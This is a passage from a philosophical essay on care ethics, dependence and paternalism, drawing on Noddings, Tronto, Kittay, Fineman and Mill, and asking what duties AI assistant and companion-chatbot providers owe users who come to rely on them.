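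This flexibility has a risk. In the jigsaw experiment by Avorn and Langer, hands-on help seems to have discouraged people from managing alone. Someone who has lost confidence like this may ask for more help, and a carer who acts on every request will provide it. Noddings could answer that a carer should attend to more than requests, and that a good listener would notice the discouragement. But then the carer needs some view of how discouragement harms a person, and that view again relies on the value of capacity.

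Tronto, a political theorist, treats the recipient's response as part of care. In Utne Reader's *The Deeply Political Act of Caring*, she recalls that she and Berenice Fisher divided care into four phases: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work, and the response of the person who receives the care. Without that last phase, nobody finds out whether the care met the need. In *Moral Boundaries*, Tronto (1993) gives the example of a volunteer who brings a hot meal to a woman with limited mobility. The volunteer could get to the next client sooner by feeding her, but the woman may prefer to feed herself. Tronto asks whose need is more pressing, the volunteer's need to get on or the woman's need to keep her dignity.

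Bennett (2023), in *Degrees of Care*, disputes the idea that care requires some recognition from the person who receives it, a view he attributes to Noddings, Tronto and Kittay. The recipient's reaction is some of the best evidence a helper can get about whether care is going well, but it is sometimes misleading. A teenager may resent a curfew that is good for him, and a lonely man may adore a friend who is slowly cutting him off from everyone else.

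Tronto also defines care more broadly than Mayeroff. In the chapter translated into French as *Defining Care* (2008), she defines it as everything people do to maintain, continue and repair their world so that they can live in it as well as possible. This definition doesn't require growth, so turning a dying man in bed counts as care just as much as teaching a child to read.

### Duties to people who depend on us

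An account of good care doesn't by itself show that anyone has to provide it. Goodin, Mackenzie and the philosopher Sarah Clark Miller argue more directly from duty, and each gives a different reason for going beyond protection.

For Goodin, the duty to protect the vulnerable comes with a duty to reduce some kinds of vulnerability. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* and his later work on welfare, he objects only to dependence that one party can exploit. Dependence is exploitable when the parties have unequal power, the weaker one needs something, only the stronger one can supply it, and the stronger one can withhold it at will. Changing any of these conditions weakens the stronger party's power over the weaker. Goodin applies his theory to the welfare state in *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities*. A poor man who lives on a rich neighbour's charity has to keep the neighbour happy. If the law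 entitles him to a benefit, he still depends on the money, but he doesn't have to please anyone to get it.

So people can fulfil Goodin's duty without building the other person's own capacity. Giving someone a legal right or a second supplier can do as much to prevent exploitation as teaching them to manage alone.

In her chapter of *Vulnerability*, a collection she edited, Mackenzie argues that anyone who responds to vulnerability should aim to enable or restore the person's autonomy as far as possible. Otherwise protection tends to become paternalism, which deepens the powerlessness that made the person vulnerable. The court order that sent Mr Mazhar to hospital without a hearing is the kind of response she wants to prevent. *Capturing and Promoting the Autonomy of Capacitous Vulnerable Adults*, Jonathan Lewis's paper on such cases, similarly criticises courts and doctors for treating vulnerability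 and autonomy as opposites.

In Catriona Mackenzie's relational theory, people develop and keep autonomy through their relationships and social circumstances. *Personal autonomy according to Catriona Mackenzie's relational theory of autonomy* lists seven conditions for autonomy in three groups. Self-determination requires the freedom and opportunity to act on one's choices. Self-governance requires the skills to make choices that fit one's values. Self-authorisation means regarding oneself as entitled to decide, which is difficult if nobody else agrees. None of these conditions requires a person to do things unaided. On this account, a helper can also damage one part of autonomy while strengthening another. For example, a nurse who makes an unwilling man practise doing up buttons improves his skill but also teaches him that his wishes don't count.

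In *A Kantian Ethic of Care?*, Miller (2005) makes the most systematic case for this view. She thinks care ethicists have said too little about why someone who doesn't feel like caring must do it anyway. She answers by adapting Immanuel Kant's argument for a duty to help others. Everyone at some point needs help they can't do without. A person who refused to help anyone, and agreed in return never to receive help, would be choosing their own ruin. Nobody can consistently will that policy, so indifference to other people's needs isn't defensible.

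The duty covers what Miller calls constitutive needs, which a person must have met to develop, keep or regain agency. Education is one example. By agency she means the ability to set goals and act on them, which takes emotional and social abilities as well as reason. The duty applies only to needs that people can't meet for themselves, and it doesn't require carers to ruin their own lives or feel affection. But carers must advance the goals that the other person sets, rather than their own idea of what is best.

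Kant's argument gives people a reason to help, but Miller's choice of needs directs that help towards agency. Someone in severe pain needs relief even if the pain leaves their agency intact, and a person who refused all future help would give up that relief as well as help with their agency. Her argument therefore supports a duty to build or protect agency, but it doesn't show that helpers owe nothing else.

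Miller also disagrees with Noddings about what should guide carers when affection runs out. Noddings says that carers then act to live up to their ideal of themselves as carers. Miller thinks they are relying on a principle, whether they admit it or not. Mrs Fidget's case gives Miller some support, since her very strong ideal of herself as a carer led her to keep doing the family's washing herself. If she had followed a principle of supporting her family's agency, she would have sent it out. Noddings could fairly reply that Mrs Fidget had the wrong ideal of a carer, because she never listened to anyone.

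### The argument in steps

Despite their differences, most of these writers could accept something like the following argument.

1. A person who has a protective duty owes it to the other person for that person's own sake.
2. Being able to act, and to decide how to live, is part of a person's good.
3. Some ways of helping weaken this ability, while others preserve or build it.
4. Helpers can often choose the better way at a reasonable cost.
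5. Therefore helpers should, where they can, help in ways that preserve or build the other person's capacity.

C. S. Lewis goes a step further:

6. Therefore helpers should try to make themselves unnecessary.

Few people would deny the premise that protection is for the protected person's sake, but it rules out helping in order to feel needed. It also counts against the nursing assistants in Hunan who took over tasks because they feared blame for a fall, although a manager who punishes every fall bears much of the responsibility.

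The claim that capacity is part of a person's good is modest enough to be plausible. Comfort, company or an hour in the garden may still matter more to someone on a given day. The claim also gives helpers a better reason to preserve an ability than to insist that the person use it, since someone who can dress herself but prefers not to has not yet lost the ability.

There is good evidence for the first half of the factual premise, that some help discourages people or rewards helplessness, at least in the short term. The nursing home experiments give only mixed evidence for the second half, that better help preserves capacity. Helpers can therefore have a duty to try seriously to preserve capacity, and to be willing to change course if that doesn't work, but they can't have a duty to succeed.

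In practice, the argument most often fails because of how much it demands of carers. A care worker who waits forty minutes for one resident to dress may leave eleven others without breakfast. Miller limits how much a carer must sacrifice and accepts that needs compete. In her example, a father may pay for his younger child's lifesaving treatment before his elder child's school fees. But a burden too great for the worker may be reasonable for the care home. If one more person on the morning shift would let residents dress themselves, the duty falls mainly on whoever decides how many staff to employ.

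With these qualifications, the argument shows that helpers should try to preserve or build capacity. It doesn't show that they should make themselves unnecessary, because people can become more capable while relying on help as much as ever. A sign-language interpreter lets a deaf woman do more at every meeting, and interpreting less each month wouldn't help her. The anxious children Lebowitz studied were different, because their parents' help was partly what kept them from learning to cope. Gradually withdrawing help therefore needs a further reason, such as evidence that the help is weakening the person or that the helper could exploit their position.

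### When growth is impossible

A person with advanced dementia will not regain lost abilities, and someone with a week to live may have no use for new ones. Mayeroff defines care as helping another person grow, and he accepts that this rules out caring for some people. He says we can comfort a man whose brain damage is too severe for any real growth, and be concerned about how he fares, but we can't care for him in this sense. This is consistent, but we learn little from his account about much of what hospice nurses do.

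Miller handles decline better because her duty includes maintaining agency as well as developing and restoring it. She also holds that agency comes in degrees. A man who can no longer manage his money may still have firm opinions about which jumper he wears, and a carer who lets him choose between two preserves that much of his agency. Her essay doesn't cover people who can't form or express goals at all. In her later book, *The Ethics of Need*, she adds the idea of dignifying care, which also applies to them. The way we meet someone's needs can grant or deny them equal moral standing, so a nurse can treat an unconscious patient with dignity or as an object.

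In the last days of a terminal illness, a patient may have no agency left to maintain, but carers still owe them pain relief and gentle handling, for reasons that have nothing to do with capacity. Tronto's definition covers such care, and Ruddick's revised definition allows for whatever pleasure the person can still feel. Building capacity is therefore an important aim of good care when there is capacity to build or keep, but care doesn't have to build capacity to count as care.

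Helpers should also be slow to decide that someone can't become more capable. Some nursing home residents did more for themselves once staff encouraged them. Staff who assume a resident can't improve won't encourage her, and her lack of progress will then seem to confirm their assumption.

### Self-sufficiency or self-direction

Most of these writers care more about self-direction than self-sufficiency. In Mayeroff's account, a person who grows becomes more self-determining. Miller requires carers to advance the other person's own goals, and a person can meet Mackenzie's conditions for autonomy while receiving round-the-clock assistance. C. S. Lewis seems to value self-sufficiency more when he writes about children learning to feed themselves, but he is happy for the Fidgets to use a laundry. Goodin has a slightly different concern, that nobody should be at a particular helper's mercy.

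Managing without help still matters, partly because it protects self-direction. A woman who can't dress herself may have to put up with a rough or careless helper she could otherwise turn away. So even a carer who values only self-direction has a reason to tell her that fingers stiffen when they aren't used.

Suppose the care worker asks the resident, who says she would rather have help. Mayeroff's rule for adults suggests that the worker can tell her that her hands may get worse without the exercise, perhaps propose that she do her own buttons on days when she feels well, and then dress her. It would also be reasonable to ask again in a month.

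### People who only sell help

A plumber has no duty to teach customers plumbing. Relying on plumbers rarely makes customers worse at anything they want to do, and they can call another plumber if one overcharges. But a duty to build capacity may still bind some people who merely sell a service, as well as parents, nurses and others who have taken responsibility for someone.

Goodin derives special responsibilities from the other person's vulnerability, not from what the helper agreed to do. The only plumber on an island in January therefore has some responsibility to a family with no heating, regardless of any contract. He owes them a repair at a fair price. He would also owe them help to become less dependent on him only if he could exploit their need, and even then, telling them about a plumber on the mainland might be enough.

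Care ethicists disagree about whether someone who sells help can be a carer. Ruddick counts paid caregivers among those who do a parent's work. Tronto notes that Noddings limits care to what is non-instrumental, which seems to exclude help given only for money. But a seller can't escape a duty by denying that selling help is care, because selling someone help may still make them vulnerable, and then Goodin's reasons apply.

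Whether someone has this duty also depends on what the customer is buying. A private tutor sells help with homework, but parents pay him so that their child will learn. If he notices that the child can no longer start a problem until he has shown her how, he owes it to her to change his methods, even if she enjoys the lessons and gets good marks. A taxi driver has no such duty to a passenger who is forgetting how to drive, because the passenger is paying only for the ride.

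The tutor also has a financial version of Mrs Fidget's need to be needed. If he charges by the hour, he loses money when the child can manage alone, so he may be slow to notice that she is ready. C. S. Lewis relied on a higher kind of love to correct the need to be needed. A tutor may have enough affection for his pupil, or enough professional pride, to tell her parents that she can stop the lessons. If he has neither, they would be wise to have someone else test her.

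## The view that dependence is not a defect

The argument that good care builds a person's capacity leaves room for lifelong dependence, but many people who accept it still assume that needing less help is better than needing more. Several philosophers and disability activists reject that assumption. Some base their case on people who will always need a great deal of care, and others on how much help supposedly independent people receive. Activists in the independent living movement add that a person can run her own life even if she needs help around the clock.

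### People who will always need care

Eva Kittay, whose objection led Ruddick to revise her account of mothering, has a daughter, Sesha, with severe intellectual disability and cerebral palsy. Kittay (2011) describes Sesha at 40 in *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*. Sesha can't speak, read or write, and she can't do anything without assistance. She loves music, baths, good food and company. Kittay thinks Sesha can still grow and develop, but is quite certain that her total dependence won't change much.

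Kittay thinks Sesha's carers have succeeded, even though Sesha still needs care after forty years, because care of the highest quality allows her to live a joyful and dignified life. They would have failed only if the aim of care were to end the need for it. Kittay also holds that the ability to give and receive care is a source of human dignity, no less than the capacity for reason. That claim is more controversial, but someone who rejects it can still agree that Sesha's carers have done their job well.

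Dependence can also bring people things they want. Kittay recalls a radio interview in which the comedian Richard Pryor called multiple sclerosis the best thing that had ever happened to him. He had never felt able to trust anyone, and now he had to trust somebody to cross a room. One man's remark is weak evidence, and many people with the disease would disagree with him. But it fits Baltes's observation that dependence can bring people company, and a therapist who recorded only how far Pryor could walk would have missed this benefit.

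According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kittay's book *Love's Labor* (1999) argues that society should pay professional workers to look after caregivers, and should give caregivers an income comparable to unemployment benefit. *Private Dependence, Public Personhood* (2014) objects that her approach treats the relationship between carer and dependant as existing before politics, and would start instead from the disabled person's membership of the political community. If a carer were neglectful, a state that owed its support mainly to carers might be slow to notice, whereas a state that recognised Kittay's daughter Sesha as a citizen would have its own reason to check how she was.

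### The self-sufficient citizen

The American legal theorist Martha Fineman extends the point from Sesha to healthy adults, who she says are never self-sufficient either. In *Vulnerability and Inevitable Inequality* (2017), she argues that the law assumes a competent adult who makes free choices and provides for himself. She traces this figure to the male citizen of the eighteenth century, whose family and servants did much of the work that sustained him.

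Fineman distinguishes two kinds of dependency. Inevitable dependency is the need for care that comes with infancy and often with illness, disability or old age. Derivative dependency is the carer's own need for money and other support, since a mother who looks after a baby all day can't earn a full wage. Fineman compares carers with soldiers, who also do a job for society but receive wages and equipment for doing it. One critic answered that some people want a child and others want a Porsche, and asked why society should subsidise either preference.

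Fineman replies that employers and the state need the future workers and citizens whom families raise. This answers the Porsche comparison well, but it works less well for Sesha or a man of ninety, who won't work in return for their care. Kittay's argument covers them better because it rests on their needs rather than on what others will get back.

Families also hide a good deal of dependency. Fineman argues in *The Nature of Dependencies and Welfare 'Reform'* that people who can't conceal their needs inside a family attract scorn for needs that everyone has. A banker's wife with no job and a single mother on benefits both live on money someone else provides, but few people would call the banker's wife a dependency problem.

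Fineman calls everyone vulnerable and objects to singling out "vulnerable populations" because the label stigmatises them, so she needs another way to decide who should get help first. She uses resilience, the ability to recover from harm and setbacks. People build resilience through institutions that provide such things as housing, education and a sense of belonging. If two people lose their jobs, the one with savings, qualifications and a supportive family will probably recover sooner, so the other has the stronger claim to help. Her theory therefore does give the state a reason to increase what people can do and cope with.

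The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre makes a related case about character in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999). He starts from the fact that humans are animals who begin life helpless, fall ill and grow old. In a passage reprinted by For Work / Against Work, he says that people need two sets of virtues to flourish: those that enable them to reason independently and answer for their decisions, and the virtues of acknowledged dependence, which enable them to recognise how much they rely on others.

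Atkins, reviewing *Dependent Rational Animals*, explains the second set by contrast with Aristotle's "magnanimous" man, who is ashamed of needing anything. MacIntyre would have people admit their needs, feel gratitude and be generous in turn, giving without calculating the return because nobody knows in advance who will need them or how much. He still values independence of mind. He thinks people acquire it from teachers generous enough to encourage it, and keep it by discussing their reasoning with others who can correct them.

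Gratitude and generosity do little to protect people from someone who has power over them and doesn't care about them. *Natural Rights and Human Vulnerability* (2002) begins with Afghan widows who supported their children by working in bakeries. After taking power in 1996, the Taliban ordered women out of the workforce and refused to exempt the bakers, even though relief organisations employed them. The article criticises MacIntyre for rejecting natural rights, which such women might use to make a claim. A theory of rights would almost certainly not have stopped the Taliban either. But a person who is told only to be grateful for help may find it hard to complain when the help is bad, and a right gives her grounds to complain.

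### How "dependency" became a term of blame

In *A Genealogy of Dependency* (1994), the philosopher Nancy Fraser and the historian Linda Gordon trace how English speakers came to treat dependency as a fault. They distinguish four meanings of the word: relying on someone else for a living, lacking a separate legal identity, living under another's political rule, and having a character trait such as weak will or excessive neediness.

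Before industrialisation the fourth meaning barely existed. A dependant was someone who worked for another person or belonged to their household, as most people did, and the word carried no disgrace. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries white working men won political rights and began to describe earning a wage as independence, even though they still took orders from an employer. Dependency then came to describe people outside wage labour, such as paupers, slaves and housewives. The word's use in relation to empire changed too. People had once called colonies dependent because an empire had conquered them, but imperialists later claimed that some peoples were dependent by nature and that this justified conquering them.

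American reformers in the 1890s began saying "dependent" instead of "pauper" to spare poor people shame. It didn't work, and in the 1930s the New Deal made matters worse by providing unemployment and old-age insurance as entitlements while giving poor mothers very small payments, with means tests and home visits. Fraser and Gordon report that the Social Security Board deliberately stigmatised the aid to mothers, and pressed states to keep payments low, so that old-age insurance would look more dignified. By the 1980s "dependency" in American politics usually referred to poor single mothers, above all young black ones. Hardly anyone applied it to pensioners, farmers with government loans or defence contractors. In 1996 Congress replaced the mothers' programme with time-limited aid, and included ending needy parents' dependence on government benefits among the law's stated purposes.

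The history of the word gives us reason to ask whether a complaint about dependence concerns someone's character or the terms on which she gets help, but it can't show that dependence is harmless. Fraser and Gordon accept that living on welfare may have demoralised many women, though it also let some of them leave abusive men without giving up their children. Edward Sparer, a lawyer for the welfare rights movement, objected to the terms of the help. He wrote that whether it is bad to depend on a welfare cheque depends on whether a better source of income is available. The real problem, he thought, was that claimants depended on "the whim of the caseworker". He wanted them to have a legal right to the money, much as Goodin preferred an entitlement over charity from a rich neighbour.

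### Independence as control over one's help

Disabled activists similarly redefined independence. Judy Heumann, one of the founders of the independent living movement, wrote that it means "being able to make independent decisions," not doing things physically alone. On this view, an assistant's role is to carry out a disabled person's decisions rather than make them. The British writer Michael Oliver argued that economic, political and social forces, not the limits of their bodies, make disabled people dependent.

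Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026), in *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, mention a power wheelchair user who gets about "independently" on paved roads, using electricity and a chair that other people maintain. Suppose she is an accountant who can't get out of bed, wash or dress without help, so she has hired and trained three assistants. One arrives at half past six, the time she chose, and by eight she is on her way to work in a chair that charged overnight. In the evening she goes to choir practice until ten, and another assistant helps her to bed at eleven.

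Now suppose an agency runs her care. It sends someone, often a stranger, between seven and ten in the morning, and puts her to bed at eight because the shift ends then. She has the same body, the same chair and the same number of hours of help, but she can't keep the job or stay in the choir. In both versions she depends heavily on her helpers, and a two-day power cut would trap her at home. Only the first version gives her much self-direction, and her self-sufficiency can't explain the difference because it is the same in both.

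Kittay admires what the movement achieved but has two objections to its ideal. Its emphasis on choice leaves out people like Sesha, who may never be able to hire an assistant or set a timetable. Kittay also asks what happens to the helpers' independence if the accountant's independence consists of control over them. A helper who reaches the accountant's house at half past six may have left small children asleep at home.

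Decent pay and fixed hours largely meet the second objection, because an employer can direct a person's work without controlling the rest of her life. The first is harder to meet. Carers can learn what Sesha enjoys and play the music she likes, but they are interpreting her, and she can't dismiss them if they get it wrong. Kittay is surely right that Sesha needs attentive and respectful relationships, but someone outside the relationship should also monitor it, to provide the kind of check that the accountant has when he can sack an assistant.

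Assistive technology researchers are now having this argument. In 2018 Cynthia Bennett and colleagues urged designers to study interdependence, the ways disabled people give and receive help, as well as independence, but left open how to choose between the two. Jang and colleagues address that question in a review of 90 papers from 2011 to 2025 on the social side of assistive technology. They found that researchers often used "autonomy" to mean operating a device without anyone's help. In one study, a smartwatch system designed to help children manage their own routines reduced their parents' involvement even when the children preferred to do things together. Other researchers found that some wheelchair users sometimes let a carer do a task because using the device took more effort than it was worth.

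Jang and colleagues propose that designers ask "Do they get to decide?" instead of "Can they do it?" Their goal is relational sovereignty, a disabled person's recognised authority to choose when to act alone and when to act with others, and on what terms. They map it on two axes. One runs from acting independently to acting interdependently, and the other from having one's authority recognised to having it only on conditions that others set. A man whom services have left alone with a device he can't repair acts independently, and a woman whose helpers overrule her acts with others, but both have authority only on others' conditions.

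The first author chose the 90 papers from a set of 605 because they had a lot to say about independence and interdependence, so we can't tell from the review how often the two conflict. The examples do show that they can, and that counting the tasks a person does alone doesn't tell us which arrangement serves her better. Jang and colleagues use the word "dependence" only for arrangements whose terms other people impose, so in their vocabulary the accountant with her own assistants isn't dependent at all. It seems clearer to say that she is very dependent, since she would lose almost everything if the help stopped, but that her dependence does her little harm.

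### Self-sufficiency, growth and exploitation

These arguments refute the idea that everyone should aim for self-sufficiency. By that standard, Sesha's life would be a failure, and the accountant might have to spend her mornings struggling to put on a sock. A defender could reply that doctors rightly aim at health even though nobody is perfectly healthy. That is a fair reply if the only objection is that complete self-sufficiency is impossible. But people seldom have to give up what they care about to be healthier, whereas managing without help can mean losing a job or an evening with friends. Self-sufficiency is worth having when it requires little sacrifice or protects something else, but it is a poor measure of how well someone's life is going.

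Most of these writers distinguish growth from self-sufficiency and want people to grow. Kittay says that Sesha can still develop. MacIntyre praises teachers who encourage their pupils to think for themselves, and Fineman wants institutions to make people more resilient. The accountant could become much better at choosing assistants and managing their pay while needing as much lifting as before. But helpers cannot use the case against self-sufficiency as an excuse for letting a person lose abilities they want to keep.

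Conclusions about one kind of dependence also don't automatically apply to another. *Four Paradigm Cases of Dependency in Care Relations* (2020) argues that care theorists disagree partly because they have different people in mind: an infant, a physically disabled person, a person with a profound intellectual disability, or a refugee. None of these is much like a healthy student who needs an AI assistant for the essays he enrolled to learn to write. Sesha's example shows that the student's need for help is no reason to despise him, but he may still have lost something.

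The arguments also do not excuse a helper who cultivates dependence and profits from it. Disabled people were among the first to complain about this. The British Council of Organisations of Disabled People, which Kittay quotes, protested that professional services had made many disabled people passive, which might be good for service providers' careers but was bad for everyone else. Kittay accepts that unjust institutions create much dependence that is "unnecessary and stultifying."

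Kittay is less careful in *Dependency*, where she remarks that we might as well decry our dependence on air as our dependence on government services and on one another. Air is different because nobody can raise its price or threaten to cut it off. Her comparison of farmers and carers is more useful. We all depend on farmers for food, but we buy it through shops and never meet them, whereas a carer is in the room and controls when a person eats, washes and goes to bed. Suppose the company that made the accountant's wheelchair locked its software so that only its own engineers could repair it, then doubled the price of repairs. The accountant would then have a new and serious complaint, even though she needed the chair no more than before.

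The artist and disability scholar Sunaura Taylor worries, in *On Vulnerability*, that calling people vulnerable makes the danger sound like one of their traits and hides whoever is causing it. She prefers "endangered" because it prompts the question "by whom?" The same applies to dependence. Calling the lonely man with the chatbot a dependent personality repeats the habit that Fraser and Gordon describe. A critic should ask who made him dependent and what they gain from it.

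### Help that someone else can withdraw

A chatbot company might compare its product to the accountant's wheelchair. If she can depend on machines and other people and still direct her life, perhaps the lonely man can too. An obvious reply is that she can replace most of her help. She can advertise for a new assistant if one leaves, or take the chair to a different repair firm. The man relies on one companion from one provider, which can change it or shut it down, as happened to Mike. Another app could offer him conversation but not the same companion.

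But carers and public services can withdraw as well. Jang and colleagues cite studies in which inflexible insurance left people without the devices they needed, and others in which support for disabled people was at risk of collapse after the one employee who championed it left. An assistant may resign, and a parent will eventually die. Nor could a hired carer replace Kittay in Sesha's life. If it were wrong to let someone depend on an irreplaceable person who might leave or die, it would be wrong to have children or to marry.

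So the complaint can't rest on irreplaceability alone. Goodin's account of exploitable dependence is more exact because it also includes whether the stronger party can withhold help at will. A parent has enormous power over a child like Sesha, but love restrains most parents, and the law forbids them simply to walk away. A local authority that cuts a disabled woman's hours of care may have to answer to a court or to voters. Where these checks are weak, as they often are, she has much the same grievance against the authority as the man might have against the company. The failures of public services are therefore a reason to hold those services to a higher standard, and they don't excuse the provider.

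If losing the companion would devastate the man, the provider has something like a carer's hold over the person in her care, and it may have neither a carer's affection nor a carer's legal duties to restrain it. Although he chooses when to talk and what about, the provider decides how the companion behaves, what it remembers and whether it will be there next year. This puts him closer to the accountant under the agency's control than to the one who hires her own staff.

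## The view that reliance is the user's own choice

The lonely man is an adult who knows he is talking to a machine and opens the app every night because he wants to. On a liberal view, how he spends his evenings is his own business, even if the provider's control over his companion seems to put him in a weak position. A provider, on this view, owes adults a product that works, accurate information about it and no manipulation. It has no further duty to make them less reliant, just as a bookshop has no duty to make its customers go out more.

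### Mill's argument

The classic source for this view is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which argues that society may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". Mill thought that a man cares far more about how his own life goes than anyone else does, except people closely attached to him, and that even an ordinary man knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than outsiders can. Outsiders have to go by general rules, which may be wrong, and they may misapply even the right ones. They can press advice on him, but he makes the final decision.

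Mill's example of poison shows how a duty to inform fits with this view. The law may require a warning label, because any buyer would want to know that the product is poisonous. Requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale would make poison expensive, and sometimes impossible to get, for people with a legitimate use for it. By analogy, the companion's provider should tell the man that it may change the companion or close the service, and tell him what researchers have found about heavy use. But it shouldn't require him to prove that he has friends before he can log in.

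But Mill was writing about laws and social pressure. A company that decides its assistant won't write whole essays coerces nobody, and its customers can go elsewhere. His principle is therefore an argument against laws that force independence on users, but liberals need other arguments to show that a provider would wrong users by encouraging it.

### Skills that people are right to give up

Few adults still do long division by hand, and many drivers can't read a paper map. Most of them are better off without the skill, because keeping it up would take more time than they lose when a battery occasionally dies. A baker who pays someone to mend the oven makes a similar choice. Anyone who thinks AI providers must help users rely on them less has to explain why calculator makers don't have the same duty.

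*Who's in Charge?* offers a test for telling these cases apart. Under this test, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on them. People who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS are therefore not disempowered. The same goes for losing the ability to do sums or read maps, but writing is harder to classify. Many people find out what they think by drafting, so if they stop, they could lose a way of forming their views as well as a way of producing text. A clerk who no longer drafts the forty delivery notices he sends each day does not have this problem.

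Mill also thought people should often do things for themselves even when officials would do them better, because doing so exercises their judgement. He gave jury service as one example. But he meant this as a reason for governments to leave tasks to citizens, and it doesn't justify making adults practise against their will.

### The insult in being told to manage alone

A woman who has run a shop for thirty years asks an AI assistant to write to her landlord about a leaking roof, and it gives her tips on writing the letter herself. Residents in the jigsaw experiment seem to have taken unwanted help as criticism of their ability, and the shopkeeper could fairly take this refusal as criticism of her judgement, since she had already decided how to use her afternoon.

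The legal scholar Nicolas Cornell, in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* (2015), argues that paternalism is wrong in the way an insult is, because it implies that the other person can't make good judgements for herself. Paternalism doesn't have to involve force. Cornell cites an example from the philosopher Peter de Marneffe in which a government offers gay people free therapy to change their orientation, hoping to make them happier. Cornell considers the offer paternalistic even though nobody has to accept it.

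Fox (2019), in *What's Special about the Insult of Paternalism?*, replies that the insult in paternalism is just one form of a more general failure to respect someone as a person. The shopkeeper has a complaint whether or not Fox is right. But a pupil whose tutor gives her a hint instead of an answer has none, because she came to learn. Asking the shopkeeper once whether she wants a finished letter or help with her own wouldn't insult her either. The argument counts against refusals and lectures, but a provider can still make offers like this.

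### What a provider cannot know

Two women each ask an assistant to write forty emails a week. One is avoiding a skill that her job requires. The other has had a stroke and knows what she wants to say but can't find the words. Their requests may look identical to the provider, which knows much less about either of them than a care worker knows about a resident.

People also want different things from the same tool. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), a study of unrequested AI help, found that participants disagreed about how and when the help should start. It also warns that such help could lower people's confidence in their own abilities. That risk may well be real, but a single rule will suit some users badly.

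Many proposed remedies add friction, meaning deliberate obstacles such as delays, daily limits or a requirement to try the task first. Mill objected to similar policies. He argued that limiting the number of beer-houses to reduce temptation inconvenienced everyone because some people would drink too much, and that raising the price of drink amounted to prohibition for people who couldn't pay. Friction is also likely to burden some users far more than others. A fast typist can produce a rough draft in five minutes, while the woman who had the stroke might need all morning. A nightly limit hardly matters to someone who can phone her sister, but it could leave the lonely man with nobody to talk to. The provider could exempt disabled users, but then they would have to disclose a disability to a company to get the service that everyone used to have.

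This is a strong argument against compulsory friction but a weaker one against optional tools. Providers also sometimes know about a user's circumstances. If a man writes that he has stopped seeing his friends because he prefers the app, the provider has better evidence about his situation than any general rule could supply.

### Soft and hard paternalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy without their consent, in the belief that this will do them good. Soft paternalists would allow this only to make sure the person is acting voluntarily and knows the relevant facts. Hard paternalists would sometimes interfere even when both are true.

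The standard illustration is Mill's unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn a man who is about to cross, a bystander may seize him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. A soft paternalist would hold him only long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger, while a hard paternalist might keep holding him even if he does. When the danger is uncertain, Mill would only warn the person, unless they are a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

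A soft paternalist could approve of a provider interrupting the lonely man at three in the morning, five hours into a conversation, to ask whether he wants to go on, and letting him continue if he says yes. A hard paternalist could approve of the provider cutting him off at midnight, even though he had thought it over and wanted to stay. Most liberals can accept the interruption, so their critics do best to argue that people's choices about AI are often less voluntary, or less informed, than they look.

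### Choices that the product has shaped

One reason for doubt is that the product may have created the preference that is supposed to justify it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein ran into this problem when defending nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. He and the economist Richard Thaler say that nudges should make people better off as they themselves judge it. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) imagines Mary, who is automatically enrolled in a cheap health plan, likes it and stays. If she had started with an expensive plan, she would have liked that too. Her approval doesn't show which plan is better for her, so Sunstein would look directly at her welfare or at what well-informed people choose when they have to decide. Similarly, the lonely man is glad he found the companion, but he might have been just as glad if he had found a chess club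 instead.

Many things shape our tastes, though, and nobody distrusts a love of novels just because reading them produced it. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, proposes a narrower test, under which influence undermines autonomy when it is covert, meaning that it would stop explaining the person's preference if he knew about it. Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which advertisements link a brand of cosmetics to an unconscious desire for adventure. If the advertisements openly told adventurous people to buy the brand, they would laugh at them.

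The man could learn that his companion asks about his day because the question brings users back, and still enjoy being asked. He might feel differently about a message that seemed spontaneous if he learned that the company had timed it for the hour when he was likely to be loneliest.

Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, tried something close to this test. They built a companion called Day, and 22 adults talked to it for a month without knowing that it had a goal for each conversation. When the researchers revealed the goals, some people felt more in control, while others became disenchanted. The study is too small and short to show much about the wider public, but it suggests that the same design can pass the test for one user and fail it for another. Liberals can accept Colburn's test because they already oppose manipulation, but it would rule out more than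 lying.

### Weak will and gradual loss

People also choose things they wish they didn't. The economist Robert Sugden doubted that many would admit to this, so Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue. About 70% agreed that they did, most of them only somewhat. Sunstein had first told them that many people believe they have such an issue, which probably raised the figure. The result also doesn't show that they would want a chatbot to limit how much they could use it. But it does give providers a reason to offer limits that users can set for themselves. Liberals can hardly object to such limits, because the user consents to them.

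Mill also thought that drink dealers' interest in encouraging excess was "a real evil" that justified restrictions on them, although he opposed prohibition. A provider that offers a time limit but hides it in a menu because heavy users are profitable can't claim his support.

Gradual loss is harder for liberals to address. Suppose the man could ring his brother each evening but uses the app because it is easier. No single evening matters much, but after two years his brother no longer expects a call. Mill treated a voluntary choice as evidence that the chooser finds the thing chosen at least bearable, but in about seven hundred such choices the man never chose to lose touch with his brother.

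*Who's in Charge?* argues that small effects of this kind compound, and that people can drift into circumstances that don't reflect their values without noticing. In feedback from users of the Claude assistant, conversations that the researchers considered risky in this way got higher approval than average. Some people who had sent messages drafted by the AI later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that users had acted against their values in only about 18 of every 100,000 conversations, but people with regrets don't necessarily tell the chatbot. The paper concedes that the approval may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. Ratings can't settle the matter, because they don't record how users feel about a conversation six months later.

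Liberals can answer much of this objection by taking the duty to inform more seriously. Every few months the provider could show the man how his use had changed and ask whether he was happy with it. He would then be making a choice about his overall pattern of use, perhaps for the first time.

### Children

Mill excluded children from his principle. With a child, the burden of proof falls on those who oppose paternalism, and Mill blamed society if it let many people grow up unable to think ahead. So a provider can't defend a twelve-year-old's reliance simply by saying that she chose it. Her reliance could also limit her freedom later, since an adult who never learned to write an argument can't choose between writing one and delegating it.

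### Reflective endorsement

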